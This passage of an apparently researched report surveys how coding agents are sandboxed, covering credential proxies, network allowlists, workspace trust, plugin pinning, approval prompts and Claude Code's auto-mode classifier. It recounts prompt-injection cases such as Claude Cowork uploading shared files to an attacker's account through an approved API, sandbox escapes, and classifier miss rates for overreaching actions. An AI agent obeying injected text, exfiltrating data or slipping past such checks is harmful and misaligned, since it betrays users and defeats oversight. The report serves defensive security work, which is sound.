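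Placeholders also fail when a program has to calculate something with the key. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires each request to include a signature computed from the key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. Claude Code's proxy can re-sign ordinary Amazon requests with the real key, but not streaming uploads. OpenAI recommends keeping the key in the developer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation. For SSH, the standard way to log in to remote computers, Docker connects the sandbox to a helper program that holds the keys on the host. Programs in the sandbox can get signatures from the helper but can't copy the keys.

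### Whether a secret outside the sandbox can still cause harm

Anthropic argues that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whether the cause is a careless user, a misbehaving model or an attacker. This is largely right about the secret itself, but a service may send the secret back, for instance in an error message that repeats the original request. When Docker's proxy has inserted a user-defined secret, it checks the reply and masks any copy it recognises. Docker acknowledges that the proxy can't recognise every form a secret might take.

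Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Docker notes that an agent with a GitHub token it never sees can still open pull requests, file issues and post comments. The proxy adds the token to harmful requests as well as useful ones. Hiding the token does prevent an attacker from stealing it and using it later, but the attacker can still misuse it through the agent during the session. Giving the token narrower permissions reduces that risk.

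Hiding credentials also does not protect the source code, which the agent has to read to do its job. In one case reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork to send other files from the shared folder to an attacker through an approved site. The user's credentials were kept on the host, but the attacker did not need them. The measures in this section therefore do not remove the main risk for a company whose most valuable secret is its code.

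In the planted-issue example, the agent can't open the credentials file if a read rule covers it. In a virtual machine like Cowork's, the file isn't there unless the user shared its folder. If the developer has masked the secret on Linux, a command that reads the file gets a placeholder, so even a successful web request gives the attacker nothing useful.

But the issue could instead contain instructions to copy code from a private repository into a public comment. The proxy would supply the GitHub token because GitHub is an approved destination. With a token that covers only the public project, the agent couldn't open the private repository. If the bug fix depends on private code, though, the developer has to grant access to it, and a token that also permits public comments would let the agent publish what it reads.

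## Limits on network access

Egress control (a limit on outgoing network traffic) can keep private data from reaching an attacker even after an agent has read it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a case much like the planted issue, in which a script sends details of the latest code change to a stranger's server. Most products let developers allow access to some destinations for packages and documentation, and the protection depends on which destinations they allow.

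### How a request leaves the sandbox

When a sandboxed command in Claude Code tries to download a package, it has to go through a proxy that Claude Code runs on the same computer, outside the sandbox. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network namespace, a private copy of the system's networking with no connection to the real network. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks direct connections. Environment variables direct programs to the proxy, and common tools such as `npm`, `curl` and Git over HTTPS follow them. Unlike in OpenAI's prototype Windows sandbox, a program that ignores the variables can't connect, because it has no direct route.

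The proxy compares the requested hostname, such as `registry.npmjs.org`, with the developer's lists of allowed and denied domains:

- **Denied:** the proxy refuses the connection in every permission mode.
- **Allowed:** the proxy looks up the hostname's address and connects, unless the name leads only to a local address. This exception protects, among other things, the internal address from which programs on a cloud server can request information about it. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name led to.
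- **On neither list:** the command normally waits while the user decides whether to allow the site, either for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude instead lists the sites a command needs, and the reviewer model judges the list together with the command. Its approval covers that command only.

A developer can also set a strict allowlist, which makes the proxy refuse unlisted sites without asking. This matters most for people who turn off permission prompts. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, the proxy lets commands reach any site the developer hasn't denied, unless a strict or administrator-controlled allowlist is on. Someone who turns on the sandbox to make up for the missing prompts could easily overlook this.

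By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect what a command sends and relies on the hostname that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its destination, and advises anyone who needs a stronger guarantee to install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Codex has a related weakness. Its proxy checks that a hostname doesn't resolve to a private address, but the address can change between the check and the connection. OpenAI calls the check "best-effort" and recommends a further limit at a lower level of the network for anyone who faces that kind of attack.

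### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Limits on which files an agent can write to don't stop it from sending out data it can read, but without them the agent can easily undo the network limit. Claude Code has a setting that turns off file isolation and leaves network isolation on, for developers who only want to control where commands connect. With this setting, a sandboxed command could edit a shell startup file, replace a program that the developer often runs, or change Claude Code's own settings, and so gain wider access the next time any of these is used. Anthropic notes that even an administrator's lock on the list of domains doesn't fully solve this, because the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox. A project's settings can't turn file isolation off.

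Connections within the developer's computer can also undo both limits. Programs on the same machine often communicate through Unix sockets, which appear as files. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command with access to Docker's socket effectively has access to the whole computer. On a Mac, a developer can turn on a setting that lets tests reach a local web server, but it also opens every other service on the machine. A sandboxed command could then use one of those services, such as a debugger that requires no password, to act outside the sandbox. Codex blocks local and private addresses by default and lets the developer add exact exceptions.

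### From no network to open access

The common settings, from strictest to loosest, are:

| Setting | What the agent can do | How private data could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Run commands offline | Through tools that the limit doesn't cover, such as MCP servers |
| Cached pages only | Search saved copies of web pages, with commands still offline | As above; a saved page gives its owner no request to read |
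| Allowlist, retrieval requests only | Download from listed sites | In the address of a request to a listed site |
| Allowlist | Download from listed sites and upload to them | Through anything on a listed site that accepts data |
| Open access | Contact any site | Through any site |

Even the first setting applies only to the agent's commands. The harness still has to send the prompt to the model. Anthropic points out that isolation therefore doesn't change what its servers receive, including the files Claude reads.

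Codex's built-in web search uses cached pages by default, as Lockdown Mode does for browsing in ChatGPT. The pages come from an index that OpenAI maintains, so a search doesn't contact the original site and an attacker who runs that site learns nothing from it. The cached text can still contain an injected instruction, and OpenAI advises treating it as untrusted. If a developer gives Codex full access to the computer, web search switches to live results by default.

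Codex cloud can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which web software uses to retrieve information, and block types such as POST and PUT, which programs use to upload data. This removes the most convenient way to send stolen data out, but the address in a GET request can carry data too. To steal data this way through a well-known site, an attacker would need some way to see which addresses the agent had requested. The limit can also break harmless work, since Git uses POST requests even to fetch code over HTTPS.

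Developers can fairly easily give Codex open network access by mistake on their own computers. One setting turns on network access for commands, and a separate one turns on the proxy that enforces domain rules. Commands stay offline if only the proxy is on, but they can contact any site if only network access is on. A developer who wants to allow a single site needs both settings, but the more obvious one is network access, which is dangerous on its own. It would be safer if turning on network access also started the proxy with an empty allowlist.

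Other vendors offer a similar range. *Internet Access*, from the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, lists three levels for the web version: the minimum connections, common dependencies and open internet. Users can also write their own allowlist.

### Defaults in Codex, Claude Code and GitHub's cloud agent

| Product | What commands can reach by default | If a command tries another site | What the limit doesn't cover |
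|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the developer's computer | Nothing | Codex asks the user, or a reviewer model if the user has chosen one | MCP servers |
| Codex cloud | Nothing once the agent starts | The request fails | The setup script, which has full internet access |
| Claude Code, sandbox off | Any site, if the command may run | The sandbox plays no part | Everything |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Nothing until someone approves a site | Claude Code asks the user, or the reviewer model in auto mode | The built-in web tools, MCP servers and hooks |
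| GitHub's cloud agent | GitHub's own services and a list of package sources | The request fails, and GitHub adds a warning to the pull request | MCP servers and setup steps |

Agents on a developer's computer can ask for permission because someone is usually there to answer. A cloud agent often works unattended, so its vendor has to choose the allowed sites in advance or leave the choice to whoever sets up the project. When OpenAI added optional internet access to Codex cloud in June 2025, it kept access off by default and provided an allowlist for people who turn it on. Willison thought this approach looked sensible.

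GitHub's default is looser. Its cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent, works on GitHub's servers and submits its changes as pull requests. A firewall limits the agent's internet access, but by default it allows sites on a recommended list. The list covers package sources for operating systems and a dozen programming languages, container registries, certificate authorities and the sites that supply browsers for automated testing. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced controls that let a project add sites, turn off the recommended list or turn off the firewall. Organisation owners can now set these controls for every project, but by default each project's administrators set them.

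The firewall applies to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It doesn't apply to MCP servers, processes started in the project's setup steps, or anything outside the GitHub Actions environment where the agent runs. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it shouldn't be considered a comprehensive security solution.

The gap for MCP servers is probably the most serious, since they usually connect an agent to outside services. In Codex, developers can close part of this gap themselves by putting an MCP server in the sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example.

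When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, a warning in the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then see, for example, that a routine bug fix involved an attempt to contact an unknown server.

### OpenAI's rules for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's employees use Codex. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some that the company never wants Codex to contact, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published configuration allows Microsoft's login service and every subdomain of `openai.com`, and blocks `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. Employees can't override these rules, give Codex full access to their computers, or let it use live web search.

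Unlisted sites already need approval, but blocking `pastebin.com` outright means that neither a tired employee nor a mistaken reviewer can let a request to it through. Nobody can list every site that accepts text from strangers, so requests to the rest still depend on the approval step. OpenAI sends requests that cross the sandbox boundary to its reviewer model, so protection for unfamiliar sites often depends on a model that can make mistakes.

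The published allowlist doesn't include `github.com`, but a separate rule lets Codex run two commands outside the sandbox without approval, one that lists pull requests and one that displays them. This seems better than allowing the whole site, because the agent can read what it needs while other commands gain no network access. The text it reads may still come from strangers.

The configuration is more permissive about local connections. It lets Codex reach programs on an employee's own computer through a setting that also turns off the guard against private-network addresses. OpenAI advises other developers in its documentation to use that setting only if they intend such wide access.

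### The approved domain in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use the company's models, so Cowork's allowlist included the API's address. The API also stores files for customers. In the case of the stolen shared files, which a third party reported to Anthropic, the malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's other files to that account through the API.

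The proxy checked that the data was going to an approved destination, but not whose account would receive it. The virtual machine, the file limits and the network limit all worked as Anthropic had designed them to.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to the API. It passes a request only if the request carries the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use a key from a file. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic had to run the token check inside the virtual machine because, on its servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program.

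An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine's operating system could presumably disable a proxy inside the machine. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work in that case, because they are enforced outside the operating system. The repair therefore stops an agent that follows bad instructions with ordinary rights, but protects less against one that can also break the machine's internal defences.

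Anthropic concluded that the software a company builds for itself tends to be its weakest layer of defence, since Anthropic's own proxy failed while the widely used isolation software underneath did not. It also concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant". A developer who approves a domain gives the agent every function that anyone can reach through it, including ones the developer has never heard of.

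Other allowlists may have the same weakness. OpenAI's rule for its staff allows all of `openai.com`, so an attacker could steal data through any service there that accepted uploads under another customer's key. SideKernel, the virtual machine that Prasakis built for Macs, has a switch that blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's API, which was the destination in the Cowork case. It would be open to the same attack unless its proxy rejects other people's keys.

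### Code hosts and package registries

Developers usually allow `github.com` so that an agent can download code. But anyone can also open an account there and post comments, file issues or publish repositories. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can enable data theft, and Docker gives the same warning about its own sandboxes. The agent doesn't need the developer's login, because an attacker can supply a different one, as in the Cowork case.

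Package registries accept new packages from outside authors, and a package can contain any text, so registries are less safe than they look to most developers, who only download from them. If a registry handles uploads and downloads at the same domain, a rule that allows the domain allows both. Codex cloud's optional list of common dependencies has about 70 domains, including the large code hosts GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. It also includes `google.com` and `azure.com`, whose owners run many services besides package downloads. OpenAI presumably chose such broad entries so that builds would work the first time, but few developers could say what all of those sites accept.

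Claude Code makes the problem a little worse by linking two permissions. If a developer permanently allows its built-in tool to fetch pages from a site, Claude Code also adds the site to the sandbox's allowlist. Any sandboxed command can then send data there, though the developer may have wanted the agent only to read some documentation. An allowlist entry without a port also opens every port on that site.

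A narrower rule has to check something besides the domain. GitHub's firewall accepts entries that name a path, so an organisation can allow only one project's folder on a package server. Codex cloud's limit on request types would block ordinary uploads to a registry. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy handles all Git traffic. According to Anthropic, it checks the repository and branch before attaching the real login, so a push to someone else's repository fails even though it goes to the same domain.

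These checks work well where vendors have built them, but the most precise ones need software written for a particular service. Anthropic could write one check for its own API and another for Git, but nobody is likely to write one for each of the 70 sites on Codex cloud's list. For most of those sites, the choice is still to allow the whole domain or block it. A company with valuable code could avoid much of this risk by keeping approved packages on an internal server and letting the agent connect only to that server, although someone would have to maintain it.

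### What network limits cost

Network limits most obviously disrupt builds. If an agent in Codex cloud needs a library halfway through a task and the setup script didn't download it, the agent can't get it by default. The developer has to change the setup script or allow some network access, then run the task again. OpenAI admits that finding the right domains can take trial and error, which is why it offers the broad preset list.

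Some tools fail in Claude Code's sandbox even when the developer has allowed the site. These include programs that ignore the proxy and anything that uses UDP, a protocol common in video calls and games. On a Mac, Git can't use SSH from inside the sandbox. If switching to HTTPS isn't possible, Anthropic suggests running Git's network commands outside the sandbox, where they can reach any site and have no file limits. A network rule that is too strict for ordinary work can therefore lead a developer to remove both network and file protections from a command.

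Better tools would reduce this temptation. Prasakis ran five networking tests on each of five sandboxes for Macs. All five could block outgoing traffic, and all but SideKernel could allow chosen sites while blocking the rest. Docker Sandboxes was the only one to pass every test and the only one to show which domains the sandbox had contacted. With that list, a developer can write an allowlist much more easily, without having to guess from error messages what a build uses.

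Cached search has a different drawback, which is that a saved page may predate the latest release of a library, so the agent can write code for a version that the project no longer uses. This could waste a lot of time if the library changes quickly. Codex lets a developer turn on live search for a single session, which seems a reasonable compromise when the task involves little private data.

Isolation can also shut out a company's monitoring software, as Cowork's virtual machine did. A proxy can restore some visibility because the sandbox's traffic passes through it. Codex can record each connection that its proxy allows or denies, along with the user's prompts and the approval decisions. At OpenAI, when monitoring software reports something odd, a separate AI agent reads these records to help the security team distinguish an attack from a harmless mistake. Codex exports these records only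 if a developer or administrator turns this on.

A record of destinations would have been little help in the Cowork case, because the upload would have appeared as an approved request to Anthropic's API. Anthropic describes a similar problem when malicious text returned by a tool leads an agent to send data out, since the log shows only a successful, authorised call. It therefore prefers to scan tool output before the model reads it, even though scanning slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

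## Limits on what a project's own files and plugins can start

A repository that a developer downloads may contain settings for the editor and the agent as well as source code, and some of these settings can start programs. Anthropic recommends project settings for the permissions, hooks, MCP servers and plugins that a whole team should share. This is convenient, but whoever writes the settings can run software on other people's computers.

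| File in the project | Ordinary use | What it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Editor tasks | Build or test the code | Scripts and other programs |
| Editor settings | Give everyone the same tools | Any program that a setting names, such as one that checks code for mistakes |
| Agent hooks | Run a command at set points in the agent's work | Any command |
| MCP configuration | Connect the agent to tools and data | A server on the developer's computer |
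| Plugin list | Give everyone the same plugins | Whatever the plugins contain |
| Instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` | Explain the project to the agent | Nothing directly, though the agent may act on what it reads |

Attackers already use such files. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran tasks from those projects.

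### VS Code's Restricted Mode

Since 2021, VS Code has limited what an unfamiliar project can start. The VS Code blog post *Workspace Trust* (summer 2021) explains why the editor asks whether the user trusts a project's authors. The editor can't determine whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the user may know. Until the user grants trust, the folder stays in Restricted Mode.

VS Code's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, lists what the mode turns off or limits. People can still read and edit code. Tasks and debugging don't run, and VS Code asks the user to trust a project before listing its tasks. VS Code also blocks the terminal, because a shell can run scripts from the folder as soon as it starts, and ignores project settings that could point to a harmful program. Extensions work fully only if their developers have declared that they support the mode, and some run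 with fewer features. The built-in PHP extension, for example, won't check code with a program specified by an untrusted project.

VS Code's agents don't run at all in a restricted folder, which protects the developer from planted text as well as planted programs. But it also means a developer can't ask the agent to check an unfamiliar project for danger before trusting it. Microsoft advises people to review the project's tasks, hooks and MCP server commands themselves first.

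When the user grants trust, these features come back and the project's settings take effect. MCP servers that the project defines can then start without further confirmation. Trust also extends to every subfolder. Trusting a general downloads folder is therefore risky, because VS Code would trust every project the developer later saved there. The documentation suggests keeping trusted and unfamiliar projects under separate parent folders.

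VS Code now opens new folders in Restricted Mode by default and shows a banner, and the user can grant trust at any time. A setting restores the older behaviour, in which VS Code asks whether to trust the folder as soon as it opens. The banner is the better design because someone who only wants to read the code never has to decide. Neither version can stop a malicious extension that the user has already installed, since an extension can ignore Restricted Mode.

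### Asking for trust before reading the settings

Asking whether the user trusts a project is useful only if the program asks before it reads or runs the project's settings. Until the user says yes, a safe program treats the folder's contents as plain text. According to Zed's *Worktree trust*, the editor doesn't parse a project's settings until the user trusts the project. If the user later clears the list of trusted projects, Zed restarts so that no server from an untrusted project keeps running.

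Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three faults in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project. If those settings defined a hook, the hook ran immediately, even if the developer had only wanted to review someone's proposed change. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed input from the folder before the user had trusted it.

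Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs the project's configuration. It advises anyone building a similar tool to treat opening a project, loading its settings, and accepting connections from local programs like requests from the internet.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, criticises this kind of repair. It counts three patches in six months for faults with the same root cause, which is that a project can supply its own settings, and argues that Anthropic fixed each fault separately without auditing the practice itself. The criticism seems fair, though the practice is hard to give up because teams rely on shared settings. Anthropic has narrowed what those settings can do. For instance, a project can no longer use them to start Claude Code in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks.

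An agent also needs a rule for when nobody is there to say whether a folder is trusted. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, Google's command-line agent stops with an error if an automated job runs it in an untrusted folder. Someone has to set up trust in advance, which is inconvenient but much safer than trusting the folder by default.

### When the agent changes the files

The user judges a project's files as they are when the question appears, but the agent can change them later. A sandbox may permit an edit that causes harm once a program outside the sandbox runs the file, as with the build script in the planted-issue example. That program may be the editor itself, which can act on some files without the user running anything.

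The 2025 assessment of Copilot found a version of this problem. VS Code saved the agent's edits to disk before the user chose whether to keep or undo them. It also reloaded some settings files as soon as they changed, so an edit to one of these files could start a program before the user had reviewed the edit. GitHub says that outside researchers reported the same weakness around that time. The VS Code team stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace and developed a confirmation step for edits to sensitive files, such as settings.

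*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported seven failures at the boundary between agents and the programs around them, and listed five as fixed. The failures affected Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity editor.

Vendors can reduce this risk by protecting the files most likely to start programs. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing many of these files, and its permission rules protect paths such as `.git`, `.claude` and the settings folders of common editors from edits made outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in auto mode, the reviewer model checks a write to a protected path even if the user has a rule allowing it. The main exception is the mode that skips permission checks, which allows these writes.

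VS Code's confirmation for sensitive files is weaker. Microsoft says the confirmation covers supported edits but doesn't guarantee protection against changes by shell commands or other tools, and that auto-approval modes can bypass it. A developer who wants to keep these files unchanged therefore also needs a sandbox that blocks writes to them.

No list of protected files can be complete, because ordinary build scripts also run commands and an agent often has good reason to edit them. Cohen and colleagues suggest tracking whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. A program outside the sandbox could then run the agent's work only after someone had reviewed it. They work for Pillar Security, which sells software that does this tracking, but the idea is sensible regardless.

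Another defence is to ask for fresh approval when a file changes. Codex does this for hooks. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that definition. If the definition changes, so does the hash, and the user must review the hook again. Hooks that a company manages centrally are exempt.

The hash covers only the hook's definition, so if the hook runs a script stored in the project, Codex doesn't check whether the script has changed. Hashing the script too would still miss changes to any other files it calls, and because developers edit scripts often, they would have to approve many harmless changes. Datadog Security Labs also found that Codex and Claude Code could start programs through other project settings once the user had trusted the folder.

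The most thorough defence is to run the editor's helpers and other developer tools inside the same boundary as the agent. If the program that reads a changed file has no more access than the agent that wrote it, an attacker gains little from the change. VS Code supports this through development containers, which hold both a project and its tools. Copilot then runs its tools in the container instead of directly on the developer's computer. However, the project may supply the container's settings, which Datadog Security Labs includes among the files that can influence what runs, so a developer should read them before using an unfamiliar project's container.

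### Plugins and the code they deliver

A plugin packages several additions to an agent so that a user can install them together. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, a Claude Code plugin can include skills (instructions for particular tasks), hooks, MCP servers and language servers. A single plugin can therefore start several programs, even if the user thinks of it as one feature.

Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) warns that a single approval gives all of these components the user's full permissions. A skill may call a command, which runs a script, which contacts an MCP server, without the user approving any of these steps individually.

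Plugins are also becoming easier to share between products. *Agent Plugins 1.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a common format that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others published on 6 August. Six products supported it on the first day, including Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The format covers only skills and MCP server configurations, which is less than Claude Code allows, but an MCP server alone can run code on the user's computer. An attacker, like any other plugin developer, no longer has to repackage a skill for each product.

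Marketplaces try to keep plugins safe by pinning each one to a single version of its code, identified by a hash. A reviewer can inspect that version, and later changes to the plugin's repository shouldn't affect anyone who installs it. Without a pin, users get whatever the repository contains at the time they install the plugin.

A pin works only if the agent checks that the code it received matches the hash. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported in September that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had not checked this properly. According to the report, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the fault, Microsoft had not, and Google didn't intend to because it was retiring Gemini CLI. The fix is for the agent to compare the code with the hash after downloading it and refuse to install anything that doesn't match. The original disclosure, AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, notes that a marketplace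 can't make this fix for its users, who have to update the agent itself.

Even a correct check doesn't help if the pinned version was malicious from the start. In June 2026, JetBrains, which makes code editors, received reports that 15 plugins in its marketplace had been built to steal users' keys for AI services. JetBrains removed the plugins and remotely disabled installed copies, but users still had to revoke any keys they had entered. Pinning therefore needs to be combined with review before publication and a way to withdraw bad versions afterwards.

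### Safe connectors can return unsafe text

A connector can deliver an attacker's instructions even if its own code contains nothing malicious. For example, an auditor may review and approve an MCP server for GitHub, which may then work as intended and fetch a README file that contains such instructions. In its account of containment, Anthropic distinguishes an audited connector from audited data. In the planted-issue example, pinning the tool that reads issues wouldn't change the text of the malicious issue.

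Remote connectors are harder to audit than local servers. A developer can read a local server's code and pin its version, but a remote server's operator can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it. Anthropic says it manages this risk by continuing to review the connectors in its directory, and it advises people to try any others on fake data first. However, according to its security documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server. A user could easily take a directory listing as a stronger endorsement than it is.

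### Whether a single trust question is enough

After attacks that used malicious repositories, a member of the VS Code team defended workspace trust as the protection against them and said its warning is strongly worded, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026). Turning off automatic tasks by default wouldn't protect someone who trusts a malicious folder, because editors also run project code when compiling, testing and suggesting completions.

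Developers have to run a project's code at some point to work on it, but they may not be able to tell which projects are safe. Datadog Security Labs calls this hard, and perhaps impossible, because a reviewer has to check every possible hiding place when an attacker needs only one. It offers a search command for suspicious settings, but cautions that a search with no results doesn't prove a project is safe.

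Developers may also trust a folder only because they want to start work. In VS Code, for example, they can't use an agent until they do. The wording of the trust prompt can make this worse. According to Adversa AI, Claude Code's older trust dialog warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code, but the version Adversa examined in 2026 no longer did.

Vendors and researchers disagree about how much to blame the user. Google lowered the severity of two of the Antigravity reports from July partly because an attacker would first have to trick someone or get them to trust a malicious repository. Pillar replied, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, that trusting such a repository is the everyday risk that coding agents create. Pillar has the stronger case, because developers routinely open unfamiliar projects,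 and a design that is safe only when they judge every one correctly will fail fairly often.

Some products ask for several narrower approvals. Codex asks separately about hooks, and Claude Code about a project's MCP servers. Snowflake's *Security* describes a desktop agent with several trust boundaries, each with its own approval. A specific request is easier to judge well because the developer has something to inspect, such as a command. But each extra request adds to the fatigue that makes people approve things without reading them.

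Asking developers whether they trust a folder doesn't protect them from malicious text that arrives from elsewhere. The developer in the planted-issue example may have written the whole project and been right to trust it, but the malicious issue comes in later through a tool, when Restricted Mode is already off.

Datadog Security Labs recommends treating agreement to trust a project as permission to run its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Mistakenly trusting a project then does much less harm. VS Code already trusts some environments automatically, including GitHub's cloud development environments and running Docker containers that the user connects to. This is reasonable if the environment contains only the project, but less so if the developer has logged in to a company's cloud account from inside it.

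## Approval of actions by people and by reviewer models

VS Code shows its trust prompt once per project, but an approval prompt can appear for almost every command an agent tries to run. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer has to allow or refuse most edits, shell commands and network access. This works only if developers read the prompts, and there is good evidence that many stop doing so.

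### How developers respond to approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users are much more critical of Claude's plans for whole tasks, and reject 39% of them.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and even a very careful person would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewer model approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that rate. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

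Many developers avoid the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow interpreters such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom because a script can do almost anything. It also found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips nearly all checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that this mode gives no protection against prompt injection and recommends it only inside containers and virtual machines, where some of those sessions presumably ran.

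Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal Codex users let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off. The researchers argue that frequent approval prompts make people less safe, because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are too broad or approve commands they don't understand.

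Approval can fail partly because the prompt leaves out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A prompt shows a command but not its effect on the user's files, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help much. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever the script contains.

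Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the work as a whole instead of each step. Anthropic points out that this kind of supervision depends on noticing when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as its commands become more complex and people run several agents at once.

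There is little research on why developers approve particular requests. *Let the Agent Do It?*, from October 2026, found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents. Much of the theory comes from research on browser warnings and phone permissions, where people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions.

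### The permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands in the project | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the reviewer model approves | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
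| Auto | Reading, ordinary edits in the project, and whatever the reviewer model approves | Claude Code blocks them, and Claude looks for another way |
| Don't ask | Reading in the project and actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | By default, Claude Code still asks before a few, such as deleting the home folder |

"Don't ask" is one of the strictest modes, although its name sounds permissive. Like the `never` policy in Codex's sandboxed modes, it refuses every request for approval. It suits automated jobs whose commands the developer knows in advance.

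Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Automated runs start in Manual mode, where Claude Code refuses anything that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls auto mode's reviewer model the classifier. Claude Code handles each action in this order:

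1. It checks the developer's permission rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule normally lets the action run.
2. If no rule matches, it allows actions that only read and edits to ordinary files in the project.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

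Developers often write broad allow rules to reduce permission prompts in Manual mode. In auto mode, those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier, so Claude Code suspends any rule that allows all shell commands or a whole interpreter until the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a harmful option the developer didn't foresee, and offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier. This setting makes routine commands slightly slower, but is probably worth using for anyone who has collected allow rules over many months.

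When Claude Code calls the classifier itself, it sends the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It leaves out Claude's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and tool results, which might contain an attacker's text. In the planted-issue example, the classifier receives the developer's request to fix a bug, followed by a command that sends a credentials file to an unknown address. That should be enough for it to block the command, even though it never receives the issue.

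If the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the name or invented it, because it doesn't see tool results. Leaving them out also doesn't fully protect the classifier, which still reads `CLAUDE.md`. That file is often part of the project, so whoever wrote the project can put text in front of the classifier. In many sessions Anthropic's servers now carry out the review, but the documented guarantee that tool results are left out covers only requests that Claude Code sends.

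The design that Anthropic described in March has two stages. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it says to block, it considers the action again with written reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts at data exfiltration:

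| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial exfiltration attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. This was a choice to accept more risk for fewer interruptions. A classifier that blocked one harmless action in twelve would be very irritating, and people might go back to turning off all checks. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine actions.

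In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force push, which can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

### Actions that auto mode should never approve

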